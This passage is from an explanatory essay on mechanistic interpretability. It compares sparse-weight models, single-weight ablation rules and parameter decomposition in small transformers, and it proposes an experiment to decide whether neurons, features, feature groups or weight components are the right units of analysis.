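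The comparison of circuit sizes is less decisive. Size is measured by counting nonzero weights, and a sparse model has fewer of these between any given set of neurons, so part of the 16-fold difference could come from the constraint itself. Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability. This fits the idea that sharing is efficient, although Gao and colleagues also attribute the extra computation to their training method and its many inactive neurons. Some sharing remained in the sparse models, especially in circuits for harder tasks.

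The superposition account predicts that removing one neuron from a sparse model will often be as clean as removing a feature from a dense one. Gao and colleagues report the effects of removing whole circuits, so their results don't directly test this prediction. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) removed single weights from MLPs. They had a language model examine where each removal changed the sparse model's predictions and write a rule for when the weight matters.

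To test a rule, they restored the weight only where the rule applied, then only where it didn't. Suppose removing the weight raises the loss by 0.010. If restoring it where the rule applies reduces the increase to 0.002, the rule accounts for 80% of the effect. If restoring it everywhere else reduces the increase only to 0.009, the other positions account for 10%. A rule passed if it accounted for at least 75% of the effect, the other positions accounted for at most 25%, and the rule applied to no more than half of the tokens.

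| Model | Nonzero weights with a reliable rule on new text |
|---|---|
| Sparse, trained on Python | 15.0% |
| Sparse, trained on simple stories | 9.6% |
| Dense, trained on simple stories | 1.5% |
| Dense, Pythia-70M | 0.4% |

The two story models have the same architecture, so the difference between them is good evidence that sparse training gives individual weights clearer roles. Weights in dense models usually have smaller effects, which makes their roles harder to detect, but the sparse models also did better among weights with effects of similar size. Still, most of the nonzero weights in the sparse models failed the test. The results also cover only individual weights, and a neuron in a dense model could have a clear role even if none of its weights does.

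### Splitting up the weights of a dense model

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, look for mechanisms in the weights of an ordinary dense model. Their method develops two earlier ones by members of the same team, attribution-based and stochastic parameter decomposition. It writes each weight matrix as a sum of simple components:

W ≈ Σ꜀ u꜀v꜀ᵀ

Each component reads the activation along one direction, v꜀, and writes along another, u꜀. There can be more components than the matrix has rows or columns, so this approach is compatible with superposition. It is an alternative to autoencoders, which look for units in activations rather than weights.

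A second network estimates how important each component is at each token. Training requires the model's output to stay the same when any combination of unimportant components is removed, including combinations chosen to change the output as much as possible. This is stricter than only testing the removal of all of them at once. Suppose one component raises a logit by 2 and another lowers it by 2. Removing both leaves the logit unchanged, but removing only one changes it, so both count as important. If two components back each other up, so that either is enough, at least one has to count as important.

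The researchers applied the method to a four-layer model with 67 million parameters. The method used about 10,000 components in total and an average of 205 at each token. The number in use stayed nearly constant as the number available increased from half to four times the usual amount, whereas transcoders used more features as they grew. The method therefore seems to avoid feature splitting, although a constant number of components doesn't prove that each run finds the same ones.

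On this view, ablating a feature can give a clean result without revealing the mechanism, because two prompts might activate the same feature through different weights and removing the feature would hide that difference. Bushnaq and colleagues ablated some components instead. In one attention layer, removing a single component sharply reduced attention to recent tokens, while removing most of the others hardly changed the average attention. The component was spread over several heads, which suggests that the heads were not the right units. But the experiment measured attention rather than behaviour. The component was also important on 97% of tokens, so removing it would probably harm many tasks.

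The components don't yet reproduce the model very well. Keeping each component only in proportion to its estimated importance raised the loss from 2.71 to 2.99, a level the original model had reached after about 9% of its training. Longer searches for harmful combinations to remove also changed the output drastically, with a KL divergence of 0.83 after 20 steps and 25 after 160. Bushnaq and colleagues say that complete robustness isn't necessarily desirable, but with a divergence this large, the claim that unimportant components can be removed in any combination is only partly supported. Some components also seemed to take part in two unrelated computations, as shared neurons do.

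### An experiment that could separate the views

The best test would compare all four kinds of unit in one model, on many more behaviours than existing studies use. Bushnaq and colleagues' model is a good choice because it has only 12,288 MLP neurons and researchers have already split up its weights. The test would still require training autoencoders and grouping the features.

1. Collect about 1,000 narrow behaviours, both common and rare, such as choosing a plural verb, closing a bracket or completing a particular name.
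2. Remove each neuron, feature, group and weight component separately, and measure the loss on every behaviour during which that unit is active.
3. Describe what the harmed behaviours have in common using half of them, and test whether the description predicts the other half.
4. Remove pairs of features as well, and compare the joint losses with the sums of the separate ones.

There are enough behaviours that if each depended on 100 neurons, the average neuron would contribute to about eight, so some reuse would be inevitable. We would then need to check whether the behaviours that share a neuron are related. A neuron that contributes to eight kinds of plural agreement has a general role, whereas one that contributes to agreement, brackets and the name "Austin" is probably shared between separate computations.

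If the superposition account is right, descriptions should predict the damage from removing features much better than the damage from removing neurons. If neurons are adequate units of analysis, descriptions should predict both about equally well. If groups of features are the right units, descriptions should best predict the damage from removing groups, and most interactions between features should occur within a group. If weight components are the right units, descriptions should best predict the damage from removing those components, and different components should sometimes produce the same feature.

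To make the comparison fair, researchers should match units by the total damage they cause and by how often they are active. They should also repeat the experiment with random directions in the same subspaces, and report common and rare behaviours separately. The superposition account predicts the most sharing for rare behaviours, so a test of common grammatical tasks could favour neurons even if the model computes most other things in superposition.
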